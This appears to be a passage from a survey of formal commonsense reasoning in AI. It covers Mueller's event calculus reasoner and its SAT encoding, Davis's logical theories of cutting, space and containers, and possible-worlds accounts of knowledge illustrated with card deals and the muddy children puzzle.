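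The story itself supplies the starting positions and two facts, Happens(PickUp(Lisa, Newspaper), 0) and Happens(Walk(Lisa, LivingRoom, Kitchen), 1). The axioms then determine the rest:

| Timepoint | Lisa | Newspaper | Is Lisa holding it? | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | living room | living room | no | picks it up |
| 1 | living room | living room | yes | walks to the kitchen |
| 2 | kitchen | kitchen | yes | |

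At timepoint 1, Lisa is holding the newspaper (C and axiom 1). She is still in the living room because nothing has moved her (A), so the newspaper is there too (axiom 5). At timepoint 2, she is in the kitchen (C and axiom 3). She is still holding the newspaper because no event has ended that (A), so the newspaper is in the kitchen too (axiom 5).

Axiom 2 is easy to overlook, but without it the newspaper's position would persist by default, and A would keep it in the living room at timepoint 2 while axiom 5 put it in the kitchen. Axiom 6 doesn't allow the newspaper to be in both rooms, so the theory would have no model. This is the ramification problem again, and the author solves it by knowing in advance which fluents a carried object's movement will affect. If the story included putting the newspaper down, the theory would need an axiom that fixes the newspaper's position and lets it persist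 again.

### Why the gun stays loaded

Axiom A applies only if no event terminates the fluent. To use it, a program must be able to infer that no events happened except those the story mentions, and that events have no effects except those in the axioms. Following Shanahan, Mueller gets the first conclusion by circumscribing Happens in the list of events alone, and the second by circumscribing Initiates, Terminates and Releases in the effect axioms alone. He leaves the persistence axioms and the facts about what is true at each time out of both circumscriptions.

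For axioms of the usual form, each step turns "if" into "if and only if". In the Yale shooting story, Terminates(e, f, t) is then true exactly when e is the shot, f is Fred being alive, and the gun is loaded at t. Happens is true only of the loading, the wait, and the shot, each at its own time.

Hanks and McDermott's theory minimised all abnormality at once, so it allowed a model in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. In Mueller's theory, the gun could become unloaded during the wait only through an extra event or effect. The theory minimises events and effects separately, without regard to whether Fred lives, and so rules out both. The gun is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies.

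The resulting persistence axioms list everything that can change a fluent, as Reiter's do, but nobody has to maintain the list by hand. When an author adds an effect axiom for a new event, the program updates the list by turning "if" into "if and only if" again.

### From axioms to a SAT solver

Mueller's program, the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner, rewrites a problem as a list of true-or-false conditions and passes the list to a SAT solver. It has no inference rules of its own for stories. A person first specifies a finite set of people, objects, places and timepoints. The program then replaces Initiates, Terminates and Releases in the core axioms with the conditions from the effect axioms. For example, axiom 1 above turns C into Happens(PickUp(p, o), t) → HoldsAt(Holding(p, o), t+1).

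This replacement greatly reduces the number of variables. Suppose a story has 10 people, 100 objects and 20 timepoints. There are 1,000 possible acts of picking something up and 1,000 possible facts about who is holding what, so Initiates alone would need 20 million variables. After the replacement, the predicates Happens, HoldsAt and ReleasedAt need 20,000 variables each.

Next the program writes out every instance of every axiom, gives each basic statement a number, and converts the result into clauses, which are statements joined by "or". Mueller's example, in which one person takes hold of one object, has two timepoints and produces six variables and ten clauses. One clause requires that the person either does not take hold of the object at timepoint 0 or is holding it at timepoint 1. Exactly one assignment of true and false satisfies all ten clauses, and the program translates it back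 into a description of the world at each timepoint.

The same encoding works for several kinds of reasoning. To check a prediction, such as the newspaper being in the kitchen at time 2, a person adds the statement that it is not there. If the solver finds no model, the prediction follows. To find an explanation, a person gives the starting and final states and leaves the events open. If Lisa is the only person in the house and only one event can happen at a time, the solver finds only one history that takes the newspaper from the living room at time 0 to the kitchen at time 2, in which she picks it up and then walks. Logicians use the term "abduction" for this search for events that would account for a fact.

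Mueller tried the program on 14 benchmark problems that Shanahan had described for the event calculus, including the Yale shooting problem. It solved 11, each in less than a second. An earlier encoding, from Shanahan and Witkowski's *Event Calculus Planning Through Satisfiability*, covered only one of the problems because it handled a much smaller part of the calculus. The three unsolved problems involved features that Mueller's program did not support, such as events made up of smaller events, or statements that one of two events happened without specifying which one.

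### Can a single timeline support planning?

Mueller's program makes plans, although Davis and Marcus consider the event calculus unsuitable for planning because its time is linear. It plans with the same search it uses for explanation, but with a goal in place of an observed fact. If Lisa wants the newspaper in the kitchen by timepoint 2, the solver returns the same two events as a plan.

The objection concerns how the event calculus represents choices. In the situation calculus, time branches, so a theory can include both outcomes: the newspaper ends up in the kitchen if Lisa picks it up first and stays behind if she doesn't. The event calculus has a single timeline, on which only one of these happens. Davis points out that calling a goal achievable then means only that it is consistent with the axioms, which is much weaker than saying that some branch reaches it. For example, a tossed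 coin landing heads is consistent with everything we know, but tossing it is not a plan for getting heads.

Mueller's algorithm handles the coin toss with a second step. After the solver finds a history that reaches the goal, the program accepts that history's events as a plan only if the goal holds in every model that contains them. The coin lands tails in some of those models, so the program rejects the toss.

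Another difficulty is that the algorithm counts every event in the history as part of the plan, including other people's actions, so a plan for Lisa might consist of someone else bringing her the newspaper. Mueller also notes an odd result with preconditions when the starting state is incomplete, for example when it doesn't specify where the newspaper is. Lisa can pick it up only if it is in the room with her, so under the axioms, picking it up counts as a "plan" for its having been there.

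Linear time therefore does not prevent planning in practice. Shanahan and Witkowski modelled their encoding on an established method by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, which also uses a SAT solver to plan along a single line of timepoints. But comparing the consequences of different choices requires several models, which a program has to compare outside the logic. Mueller developed a branching-time version of his calculus in 2007.

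### The Snowman

Mueller's most detailed experiment used an early-reader version of Raymond Briggs's *The Snowman*, one of 15 children's stories he had collected. He wrote 181 axioms for it. The largest earlier event calculus theory he listed, for cracking an egg, had 79 axioms and existed only on paper.

He divided the axioms among 11 representations. One treats rooms and outdoor areas as locations connected by doors and staircases. A person can walk through a door only if the person is awake, standing and on the correct side of it, and the door is open. Another deals with smaller objects that fall and collide. The representations of characters' minds are simple. A character can feel happy, calm or unhappy, can like or dislike things, and has a need to play that grows and then passes. Some axioms trigger events when certain conditions are true. For example, when it snows, James, who likes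 snow, becomes happy and forms an intention to play outside.

Mueller translated the text into event calculus formulas by hand. At one point the story has James get dressed and run outside. Mueller recorded that James gets dressed at timepoint 5 and walks through the front door at 10. The program worked out what must have happened in between:

| Timepoint | What James does |
|---|---|
| 6 | walks through his bedroom door |
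| 7 | walks down the stairs |
| 8 | unlocks the front door |
| 9 | opens it |

The story mentions none of these steps, and a program could use them to answer whether James went downstairs before he went out. But Mueller chose timepoints that left exactly the four free steps James needed. He also added some events and facts by hand to reduce the number of models, because the program had no method yet for selecting the history with the fewest events. The experiment is good evidence that the axioms contain the right knowledge about doors and stairs, but weaker evidence that the program could have placed the events in time by itself.

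The whole story did not fit in memory as one problem, so Mueller split it into eight segments, which together took 45 minutes on a 700 MHz computer. Writing out the clauses took about 34 of those minutes, and the SAT solver took less than four. The second segment, which includes James's trip outside, had 12,415 variables and 227,781 clauses.

Mueller left out the snowman's melting and what James thinks when he finds it gone. The axioms also have no way to create an object, so the snowballs exist from the start of the story.

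### News reports and restaurants

Mueller wanted his next systems to start from ordinary text. He turned to stories about familiar kinds of events, for which he could write a script, a fixed sequence of actions that such an event normally follows. *Understanding script based stories using commonsense reasoning* (2004) describes the first of these systems, which read news reports of terrorist incidents. It used four scripts and test data from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of contests for programs that extract facts from text. The programs filled in a template for each report, with entries such as the type of incident, the perpetrators and the targets. Mueller's system turned a filled template into an event calculus problem and built a model of the incident. He ran it both on templates that people had filled in correctly and on the output of two contest programs. He then extended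 it to ten scripts common in American literature.

In 2007 he did the same for stories about eating in a restaurant, taken from the web and from American literature. The program found the last action in the restaurant script that the text mentioned and assumed that every earlier action had happened too. It then built a model and used it to answer questions about time and space, often ones the text didn't answer. *RestKB* (2019), a library of knowledge about restaurants, describes the system as reasonably accurate on normal visits and a substantial improvement on SAM, a script program from the 1970s.

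Mueller's program failed on unusual restaurant visits. Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities*, give the example of Nicole, who orders lentil soup, hears from the waitress that it is on the house, enjoys it and leaves. Leaving is the last scripted action in the text, and paying comes before it in the script, so the program would record as a fact that Nicole paid. To prevent this, someone would have to foresee every exception and write a new script for it.

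Inclezan and colleagues replaced the scripts with characters who have goals and plans for reaching them. A customer stops carrying out a plan when its goal has already been met or has become impossible. Nicole can therefore leave without paying, and a customer who finds no lentil soup on the menu gives up on ordering it. They tested this on a small collection of stories from the internet, because Mueller's collection was proprietary. They allowed only one customer, one waiter, one cook and one dish.

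### Who has used the reasoner

IBM released the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner as open-source software in 2005, with 99 worked examples. The program's website lists work by other researchers up to about 2010. They used the program to check that web services fit together, look for unexpected interactions between software features, analyse security threats, simulate games, and reason about what a robot learns from its sensors. One project used it to fill in missing parts of a narrative for virtual cinematography.

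Most of these uses concern systems that people designed, such as software and contracts. Circumscription assumes that every relevant event and all its effects have been listed. Designers can make such a list for their own systems, but nobody has made one for a story about a child's day.

### Who writes the axioms

Mueller wrote the axioms for *The Snowman* himself, and they covered one short book for beginning readers. He hoped to reuse them for the other 14 stories but expected they would need more work. Inclezan and colleagues had the same problem with restaurant stories. They assumed that a large knowledge base already existed, but in practice they added new actions and fluents whenever a story needed them.

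Some of Mueller's axioms are also too strict. One requires anyone outdoors to be dressed. It helps the program conclude that James put his clothes on before going out, but a story in which a toddler runs into the garden naked would have no model. The reasoner supports defaults, so an author could allow for this case, but only after thinking of it.

Translating text into logic was the other bottleneck. Mueller did this by hand for *The Snowman*. He automated it for news and restaurant stories, but he had to know in advance what kind of story the program would read. Computing time was the lesser problem. Generating the clauses was slow in 2003, but SAT solvers improved greatly in the following years, and in 2017 Davis reported that they often handled thousands or millions of variables.

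Understanding even a children's story can take more spatial knowledge than Mueller's representation of rooms and doors provides. Davis (2011), in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*, studied a dozen short texts, five of them from literature, and found that understanding them often took spatial reasoning "of surprising logical complexity and geometric richness". Mueller's axioms place James's scarf on top of the snowman's head with the same relation, On, that they use for one snowball resting on another, and they do not describe how a scarf wraps around a neck.

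## Davis's approach to space and physical objects

Describing a scarf around a snowman's neck requires a spatial relation that Mueller's axioms lack. Davis has spent much of his career looking for such relations and for the axioms about solid objects that go with them. His 1990 textbook, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, has separate chapters on time, space, physics, minds, plans and society. He judges a theory by how many obvious everyday inferences it justifies. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue (2017) accept that a machine must ultimately be able to learn about the world by seeing and handling it, because children do, but they think researchers should work out what there is to learn before applying general-purpose learning methods.

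### Hayes's manifesto

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, had proposed a much larger project in his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978. He wanted one formal theory that covered, in reasonable detail, everything ordinary people know about the physical world. It should have many axioms for each concept, because the axioms linking a concept to others fix its meaning.

Hayes expected the theory to fall into clusters, groups of concepts tied together by many axioms. His examples include measuring scales, inside and outside, support, forces and movements, and liquids. Each member of a committee would formalise one cluster, and the committee would meet occasionally to fit the clusters together. Nobody would write a program until the theory was largely complete, because the compromises that make a program run can distort the knowledge in it. Forbus (1983), who wrote programs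 that reason about motion, worked in much the same spirit but objected that Hayes ignored computational issues, such as the use of diagrams.

The committee never met. Twenty years later Davis could think of no more than a dozen researchers who had done work of this kind, and on a strict reading only Hayes's own two papers qualified. The project was large and other work seemed more pressing, but Davis also saw a problem with its goal. Hayes wanted to record what ordinary people believe, which is often unclear. Researchers can most easily question themselves, but they have studied science, so their beliefs may not be typical. Anyone can see that a bump on a screw will cause more trouble than a small pit, yet few people could describe a screw's shape. Hayes told Davis that he had once spent two hours arguing about whether a picture on a wall counts as being in the room.

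It is also hard to decide how general an axiom should be. Anyone who bakes knows that the thinner you roll the dough, the more cookies you get. A theorist could state this as an axiom, or derive it from the facts that rolling leaves the volume of the dough unchanged and that volume is area times average thickness. The general version also covers paint and pie, but "volume" and "average" seem like concepts learned in school rather than common sense.

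### Collecting inferences

Davis's solution was to ask which conclusions people find obvious instead of what they believe. People with different ideas about physics give much the same answers to everyday questions, so any theory that yields those answers will do. Its conclusions must be ones a child would accept, but its axioms may use volume, averages or any other useful concept. The debate about the picture then becomes unimportant, because once a theory describes the positions of the wall and the picture, its author can define "in" whichever way is convenient.

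The method starts with choosing a microworld and collecting correct and obvious inferences about it. The researcher then describes the microworld in mathematical terms, chooses a formal language, and writes axioms that are true in the microworld and justify the inferences. After that, the researcher develops algorithms, then tries to broaden the theory and merge it with others. Davis carried out the collecting step for solid objects in *An Annotated Corpus of Examples of Commonsense Inference in Solid Object Dynamics*, grouping the examples by similarity and labelling each by the physics it needs, from pure geometry to full dynamics.

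The method also determines which mistaken beliefs to include. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Michael McCloskey, some people asked to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube drew it still curving after it had left the tube. Hayes's theory would presumably include this belief, since people hold it. Davis leaves it out because it never helps anyone reach a right answer. He keeps the equally unscientific belief that a moving object stops when nothing pushes it, which is nearly always true on Earth.

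### Cutting solid objects

In his 1993 study of cutting, Davis wanted a theory that would justify everyday conclusions about slicing, stabbing, filing and carving. Its microworld has a continuous line of time, ordinary three-dimensional space, and rigid solid objects that can move along any continuous path. A blade annihilates whatever material it passes through. If this leaves the target in separate pieces, the old object ceases to exist and each piece becomes a new object. This happens even when someone shaves off a sliver, although most people would say the original object was still there.

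Davis gave two versions of the theory, one in which objects change shape as blades remove material and one based on chunks. A chunk is any connected piece of material, whether or not anyone has cut it free, so a block of marble contains infinitely many overlapping chunks. A chunk never changes shape, and it ceases to exist as soon as a blade enters it. The chunk version is useful when a sculptor is carving what look like two stones and can see only their fronts. The sculptor doesn't know whether the stones are joined at the back, but the chunks in view are the same either way.

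Each version has eight physical axioms and four definitions in first-order logic, and both take ordinary geometry for granted. One axiom of the object version, for example, makes the material that an object loses between two times equal to the region that blades swept through, measured relative to the object. Davis proved these results, among others:

- A blade that starts outside an object cannot carve a cavity that lies wholly inside it.
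- If a convex blade moves only in straight lines, carving a convex solid with k flat faces takes at least k cuts. A cube therefore takes at least six.
- The object version and the chunk version are equivalent.

The proof of equivalence took 22 pages. Davis worked out these proofs himself. He did not expect a general theorem prover to answer anything beyond the most trivial questions from these axioms in a reasonable time.

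Davis's theory of cutting is precise about shapes but leaves out force, so a blade can cut without being sharp or moving back and forth. Davis thought that a theory with forces would be far messier, because pushing a knife through butter, sawing wood and turning a corkscrew would each need its own rules.

### What microworlds cost

One drawback Davis acknowledged in his method is that theories of different microworlds don't combine easily. For example, his theory of string defines a string as a flexible tube of constant length with a circular cross-section. A string cut halfway through has a notch in it, so by that theory it is no longer a string. Davis considered a rule that a string splits as soon as a blade enters it. This gives the right result when someone finishes the cut, but the wrong one when the knife stops halfway. Hayes's plan avoids the difficulty, at least in principle. It requires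 every axiom to be true of the whole everyday world, so a correct axiom stays correct as the theory grows.

The method also favours ideas with a clean geometric definition. Cutting through the middle of an object usually ruins it, which is obvious and useful to know, but Davis's theory of cutting cannot express this because it has no concept of what an object is for. In his lecture slides *Commonsense Physical Reasoning in Humans and Machines*, Davis (2023) used the same kind of inference, that an iPhone chopped in half with an axe won't work any more, as an example of what people know.

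There is also no good way to choose a microworld or to tell when its theory is finished. Nobody needs a program that has common sense only about cutting. Machining software already predicts the shapes of cut parts, and news reports and novels seldom raise an interesting question about cutting. The researcher therefore has to invent the test inferences, and may invent ones that suit the theory. The blocks world alone has endless variations, with blocks of different shapes, one hand or several, and continuous or discrete time. Davis complained that his field tended to ignore the ocean and "crowd around an empty Clorox bottle on the beach".

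He also complained of time wasted on imaginary borderline cases, such as whether a light is on or off at the exact instant someone switches it on. Hayes's approach has this problem too, since any exact theory must give some answer.

Davis still thought microworlds were the most promising method available. He suspected that a finished commonsense reasoner would need something like Hayes's single theory, and that microworlds would serve as practice for writing it and might then disappear.

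### Why geometry is not enough

Bennett and Cohn's *Automated Commonsense Spatial Reasoning* notes that most of the problems on one published list of commonsense challenges depend crucially on spatial information. Theorists can draw on geometry, which mathematicians have studied since before Euclid, and on powerful software for graphics and engineering design. As far as Davis knows, ordinary geometry can define every spatial relation that common sense uses and justify every inference. But a program that searched for proofs in the whole of geometry would almost never finish.

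Graphics software avoids this search by storing exact shapes and positions and calculating with them. People often lack this information. A reader can understand the Mona Lisa passage without knowing where in the Louvre the Salon Carré is. Computational geometry sometimes works with incomplete information, but most of the properties it studies aren't the ones that matter in everyday life.

In his 2023 slides, Davis listed reasons why people's knowledge of a physical situation may be incomplete. They may not be able to see all of it, or may know it only from a description. They may be thinking about a whole class of cases, or about something they are still designing. The physics may also be obscure. Few cooks know the chemistry of frying an egg, but they know the egg will stay in the pan when they pick the pan up and will become easier to lift as it cooks. Davis also raises incomplete knowledge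 as an objection to physics simulators, which need an exact starting state.

### Eight relations between regions

The most studied language for incomplete spatial knowledge is the Region Connection Calculus, or RCC-8, which David Randell and Anthony Cohn introduced in 1989. It describes regions, which can have any shape as long as they have no stray points or lines attached. Any two regions A and B stand in exactly one of eight relations:

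| Relation | Meaning | Example of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | A and B have no points in common | Portugal and Japan |
| EC, externally connected | A and B meet only at their boundaries | Portugal and Spain |
| OV, overlap | A and B share part of their interiors, and neither contains the other | Russia and Europe |
| TPP, tangential proper part | A is part of B and touches B's boundary | mainland Portugal and the Iberian Peninsula |
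| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | A lies entirely in the interior of B | Paris and France |
| TPPI, inverse of TPP | B is a tangential proper part of A | the Iberian Peninsula and mainland Portugal |
| NTPPI, inverse of NTPP | B lies entirely in the interior of A | France and Paris |
| EQ, equal | A and B are the same region | Washington and the District of Columbia |

A is a proper part of B, written PP(A, B), if either TPP(A, B) or NTPP(A, B) holds. A program can combine the relations using a table like Allen's for time intervals. For example, the Mona Lisa was disconnected from the Louvre on the Tuesday morning, and the Salon Carré is a proper part of the Louvre, so the painting was disconnected from the Salon Carré.

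The calculus also covers movement. If two regions move and change shape continuously, their relation can change only in certain steps. For example, a region inside another must partly overlap it, and then touch it from outside, before the two can become disconnected.

The eight relations cannot express shape, size or distance. Soup in a bowl and soup spilled against the outside of the bowl are both externally connected to it, because the soup touches the bowl without sharing any of its space. A theory of containers therefore needs further geometric concepts.

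### The fish in the divided lake

A biology textbook explains how one species can become two when a lake's water level falls and leaves two smaller lakes, each with its own population. The reader has to see that fish from different lakes can no longer breed with each other. Davis works through the spatial part of this inference. Place(t, x) is the region that x occupies at time t, and T0 is a time after the water has fallen. Slightly simplified, his premises are:

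1. Every member of population 1 is in lake 1 at T0: Member(f, Pop1) → PP(Place(T0, f), Place(T0, Lake1)).
2. Every member of population 2 is in lake 2 at T0.
3. Every member of either population is a fish.
4. Lake 1 and lake 2 are lakes, and they are different.
5. Both lakes exist at every time from T0 on.
6. Two different lakes that exist at the same time are disconnected: Lake(x) ∧ Lake(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ Extant(t, x) ∧ Extant(t, y) → DC(Place(t, x), Place(t, y)).
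7. A fish is always inside some lake: Fish(f) → ∃l (Lake(l) ∧ Extant(t, l) ∧ PP(Place(t, f), Place(t, l))).
8. Lakes and fish move continuously.

The conclusion is that no fish from population 1 ever touches a fish from population 2:

Member(f, Pop1) ∧ Member(g, Pop2) ∧ t ≥ T0 → DC(Place(t, f), Place(t, g))

(Davis states premise 5 only for times after T0, but the conclusion covers T0 itself, so the premise has to cover it too.)

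A fish f from population 1 starts in lake 1 (premise 1). Suppose it is later in another lake, which must be disconnected from lake 1 (premises 5 and 6). Since f and the lakes move continuously (premise 8), f must at some moment have been partly inside lake 1 and partly outside it. At that moment, f was entirely inside some lake (premises 3 and 7). That lake was not lake 1, because part of f was outside lake 1, and it was not another lake, because part of f was inside lake 1 and every other lake is disconnected from lake 1. So f never leaves lake 1. By the same argument, a fish g from population 2 never leaves lake 2. The two lakes are always disconnected (premises 4, 5 and 6), so f and g are too.

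Davis calls premise 7 "something of a cheat" because a fish can leave the water, though it soon dies there. To state this properly, the theory would need axioms about water surrounding a fish, about living and dying, and about how long a fish survives out of water compared with the distance to the other lake. Premise 7 covers only fish, but these more general axioms would also explain why readers find this kind of speciation plausible for jellyfish and octopuses but not for otters, penguins or frogs.

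The proof has other gaps. It covers only the fish alive at T0, while the textbook's point is that the populations stay apart over generations. The theory therefore needs axioms about birth and where the young live. Many fish lay eggs and can breed without touching, so proving that two fish never touch does not prove that they never breed. Davis also leaves out the general axioms that connect continuous movement with the eight relations. He estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

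Premise 5 causes another problem. Davis thinks a program should be able to answer questions about this passage such as what would happen if the water rose again a month later. The lakes would merge and the fish could mix, but premises 5 and 6 together imply that the lakes stay separate for ever.

### Pouring water and carrying boxes

Davis's studies of containers come closer to daily life. In a 2008 study of pouring, he proved that if you lift a cup partly full of water over an open pail and tilt it far enough, some of the water will end up in the pail. In *How Does a Box Work?* (2011), he studied the plan of loading objects into a box one by one and carrying the box somewhere else. He gave qualitative conditions on the box, the objects and the movement that make it virtually certain the plan will work. His theory consisted mostly of first-order statements, plus two default rules. Each paper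 needed an online supplement, 18 pages for the pouring paper and 20 for the box paper.

### Containers when almost nothing is known

Davis worked on the 2017 study with the psychologist Gary Marcus and Noah Frazier-Logue. They wanted to find out what a person can conclude about boxes, bags, bottles and pails while knowing almost nothing about their shapes or contents. In one example, Wendy traps a beetle inside a cup by putting her hand over the top, carries the cup outside and dumps the beetle on the lawn. A reader understands that the cup and hand together formed a closed container, and that Wendy took her hand away before she dumped the beetle, even if the reader isn't sure whether a beetle is an insect, a worm or a small jellyfish.

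The theory has six kinds of entity: times, regions, histories, objects, sets of objects, and actions. A history is a region that can move and change shape over time, such as the space a box takes up as someone carries it. Objects can be rigid or flexible, and nothing creates or destroys them. A single agent can travel, grasp an object, move it and let it go. Davis and colleagues distinguish four kinds of container: closed containers, open containers, open containers with the opening on top, and boxes with lids.

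For this microworld they needed 107 symbols besides the six kinds, 78 definitions and 72 axioms. All the axioms are single first-order sentences. They avoided infinite families of axioms, such as the principle of induction, which make automatic reasoning harder. Some of the axioms are very general:

- Two different objects never overlap.
- Every object moves continuously.
- An agent can grasp an object only by touching it.

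Some of Davis's axioms are general, and others are specific to containers, such as the axiom that an object in an upright open container stays inside while someone carries the container upright. The general axioms express some of the most basic physical knowledge. Even infants between two and a half and five months old stare longer when an object seems to pass through an obstacle, or is hidden in one place and turns up in another.

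The authors showed that the axioms justify five inferences:

1. An object in a rigid closed container stays there.
2. If a bag holds an object, and the bag is in a rigid closed box, the object stays in the box.
3. If walls and a red zone together enclose a ball, the ball must reach the red zone before it can reach a green zone outside.
4. If an agent can reach a small object and the inside of an upright container with plenty of room, the agent can load the object into the container. Afterwards the object, and whatever was already in the container, will be at rest inside.
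5. If an object in a lidded box is later somewhere else, and the box has not moved, then the lid must have moved.

The proof of the first inference starts from the box's rigidity, which means that its cavity lasts as long as the box does. To get out of the cavity, the object would have to move continuously through the material of the box, and at some moment the two would overlap. No two objects overlap, so the object stays inside. The same proof supports other conclusions, for example that if the object was in the box earlier and is not there now, the box wasn't rigid.

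The second inference shows how easy it is to make a mistake. In the paper's formula, the object is still in the inner container at the end, which doesn't follow because the inner container may be a bag that comes open inside the box. The paper's prose and proof sketch have the right conclusion, that the object is still in the outer box.

The proof of the fourth inference takes 300 steps, most of which show that things the agent did not touch are still where they were. Frame axioms made proofs in the situation calculus long in the same way. The online *"Containers" Paper Appendix* has formal proofs of all five inferences, along with files for SPASS, the theorem prover that verified them. Some of the files cover separate lemmas or parts of a proof. SPASS was used to check that the axioms entail these conclusions, not to write the axioms or choose which conclusions to prove.

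Unlike the box study, the container study uses no default rules, so its conclusions hold whatever else is true. The proof of the first inference would be the same even if the box also contained fifty other objects of unknown kinds and someone were tossing it up and down.

The drawback of this approach is that the theory often gives no answer. Davis and his coauthors could find no general conditions under which an agent can pick something up, so each problem has to state that the agent can grasp the object and move it safely. The theory has no geometric rules for balance, and its axioms allow an object to rest in mid-air. Davis and his coauthors describe it as "complex, highly incomplete, unimplemented, and untested".

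They estimate that the study took three person-months of solid work and built on a large body of earlier research. They calculate that 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years if effort grew in proportion, but warn that this assumption is not at all safe. At their stated rate of about 150 axioms and definitions every three months, the work would take more than 330 person-years. Nobody knows how much of common sense 200,000 axioms would cover.

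In *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, Zeng and Davis (2022) later presented a smaller-scale running program, written in Prolog, a logic programming language. It draws valid conclusions from very incomplete information about containers that someone can load, unload, seal, unseal, carry and dump. They describe its domain as a toy microworld.

### Following a cavity through time

Three difficulties recur in these studies. One is how to represent a region that moves. Hayes proposed histories for this purpose, and the container theory shows why they are useful. Water in a kettle with its lid on can come out only through the spout. The proof places an imaginary cork in the spout. Kettle, lid and cork together form a closed container, so water that leaves must pass through the place where the cork would be. An axiom about physical objects would not apply to the imaginary cork, but an axiom about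 histories does, because the cork's place is a history even if someone carries the kettle around. The same axiom covers the box in the first inference and the red zone in the third.

The drawback, Davis explains, is that someone has to write axioms guaranteeing that all the necessary histories exist. In the container theory, one axiom guarantees a lasting cavity for every cavity in a rigid object. There is no such guarantee for a flexible container such as a bag, so the problem's author has to specify that the person carrying the bag handles it safely, which by definition means that no way out opens.

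### Assuming that nobody interferes

To predict what a tower of blocks will do, a reasoner must assume that nothing outside the tower will affect it, such as, in Davis's examples, a meteor, a SWAT team or a sudden plumbing disaster. Davis calls this the assumption of isolation and considers it the most important assumption of complete information in physical reasoning.

Davis and colleagues can prove that an object in a closed rigid box stays there whatever happens outside, but most other predictions require an assumption about what else happens. They write their frame axioms by hand, because Reiter's method for the frame problem requires a complete list of what can change each fluent, and the container theory is too weak to supply one. One set of objects isolates another if the agent cannot move anything in the second set without moving something in the first. For example, a closed box isolates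 its contents. If a set of objects is isolated for some period and everything in it is stable, then nothing in it moves.

These axioms work because the microworld contains only one agent, who never bumps into things by accident, and no wind, pets or other people. The theory in the container studies thus assumes isolation and does not explain how a person in a real kitchen decides that nobody is likely to interfere in the next minute.

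### What happens between two calm states

Davis noticed in *A logical framework for commonsense predictions of solid object behaviour* (1988) that a system's behaviour over a long period may be much simpler than its behaviour from moment to moment. When a child knocks over a tower of blocks, for example, the scene is simple before the blocks fall and after they settle on the floor. In between, they slide and collide in ways that nobody could describe in detail or needs to. Methods that solve equations for every moment don't take advantage of this long-term simplicity.

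The container theory skips the complicated part with an axiom that every unstable state is eventually followed by a stable one. The axiom gives no mechanism or time limit. Under another axiom, an object falling inside an upright open container stays inside. Together, the two axioms imply that an object dropped into a box will come to rest there, however it bounces. The theory therefore handles the transition well for objects inside containers, because the walls limit where an object can go.

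Outside a container, no walls limit where objects can go. A useful theory of the falling tower would have to imply that the blocks stay fairly near where they started and move fairly slowly. In Davis's words, it must rule out that they "turn into hummingbirds, make a quick trip to Hawaii, or attain Mach 3". The container theory rules out the first, because its objects last for ever, but it has no measure of distance or speed. A ball dropped in an open field will come to rest, but the axioms allow it to do so miles away.

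## Representing what other people know, want and plan

The container theory has only one agent, so there is nobody to help or deceive. Mueller's axioms for *The Snowman* gave James moods, likes and a need to play. Most stories require more. Readers of the Mona Lisa passage understand that the curators know the painting is gone but not who has it, and that the thief knows both. Researchers have studied knowledge and belief more than any other part of everyday psychology, and their standard theory works well for card games.

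### Worlds that a player cannot rule out

The standard account of knowledge goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). A possible world is one way things could be. A person knows a fact if it is true in every possible world the person's information does not rule out.

Suppose someone deals a king, a queen and a jack to John, Sara and Tom, one card each, and each player looks only at their own card. There are six possible deals:

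| World | John | Sara | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | jack | king | queen |
| 2 | jack | queen | king |
| 3 | queen | king | jack |
| 4 | king | queen | jack |
| 5 | queen | jack | king |
| 6 | king | jack | queen |

John sees his jack, so only worlds 1 and 2 are possible for him. He knows that Sara or Tom has the king, because one of them has it in each world. He does not know whether Sara has it, because she has it in world 1 but not in world 2.

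Does John know that Sara knows whether she holds the king? To find out, take each world that John cannot rule out and look at it from Sara's side:

- In world 1, Sara holds the king. She cannot rule out worlds 1 and 3, and she has the king in both, so she knows that she holds it.
- In world 2, Sara holds the queen. She cannot rule out worlds 2 and 4, and she has the king in neither, so she knows that she does not hold it.

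Sara knows whether she holds the king in both worlds, so John knows that she knows, although he doesn't know the answer himself.

A program can do this calculation in ordinary first-order logic. Let KnowAcc(a, u, v) mean that person a, in world u, cannot rule out world v, and let King(Sara, u) mean that Sara holds the king in world u. The statement about John then becomes:

∀v (KnowAcc(John, w1, v) → [∀u (KnowAcc(Sara, v, u) → King(Sara, u)) ∨ ∀u (KnowAcc(Sara, v, u) → ¬King(Sara, u))])

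### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge between Ann and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. This holds if the fact is true in every world reachable from the actual world through a series of steps. Each step goes from the current world to one that Ann or Bob cannot rule out in the current one.

Everyone can know a fact that is not common knowledge. In the card game, all three players know that the deal is not world 4. But John does not know that Sara knows this, because he cannot rule out world 2, where she would hold the queen and could not rule out world 4. Steps from world 1 eventually reach all six worlds, so the players have common knowledge only of how the deal works. If John then truthfully says that he has the jack, everyone can discard worlds 3 to 6, and it becomes common knowledge that he has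 it.

Davis adds that common knowledge depends on how people identify one another. Suppose Ann and Bob are classmates who also play an online game as Attila and Babur, and neither has recognised the other. They have common knowledge as Attila and Babur that a monster is attacking, and as Ann and Bob that an assignment is due next week.

Striking out worlds also solves the muddy children puzzle. Alice, Bob and Carol can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. He asks Alice whether hers is muddy, and she says she doesn't know. Bob says he doesn't know about his either. Carol then says that hers is muddy.

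Alice, Bob and Carol each have a clean or muddy forehead, which makes eight possible worlds. The father's statement that at least one forehead is muddy removes the world where all three are clean. If Bob and Carol were both clean, Alice would have known that she was muddy, so her answer that she doesn't know removes that world and leaves six. Bob or Carol is muddy in each of the six. If Carol were clean, Bob would have known that he was muddy, so his answer that he doesn't know removes two more worlds. Carol is muddy in all four remaining worlds, so she can tell that she is muddy without seeing the other two foreheads.

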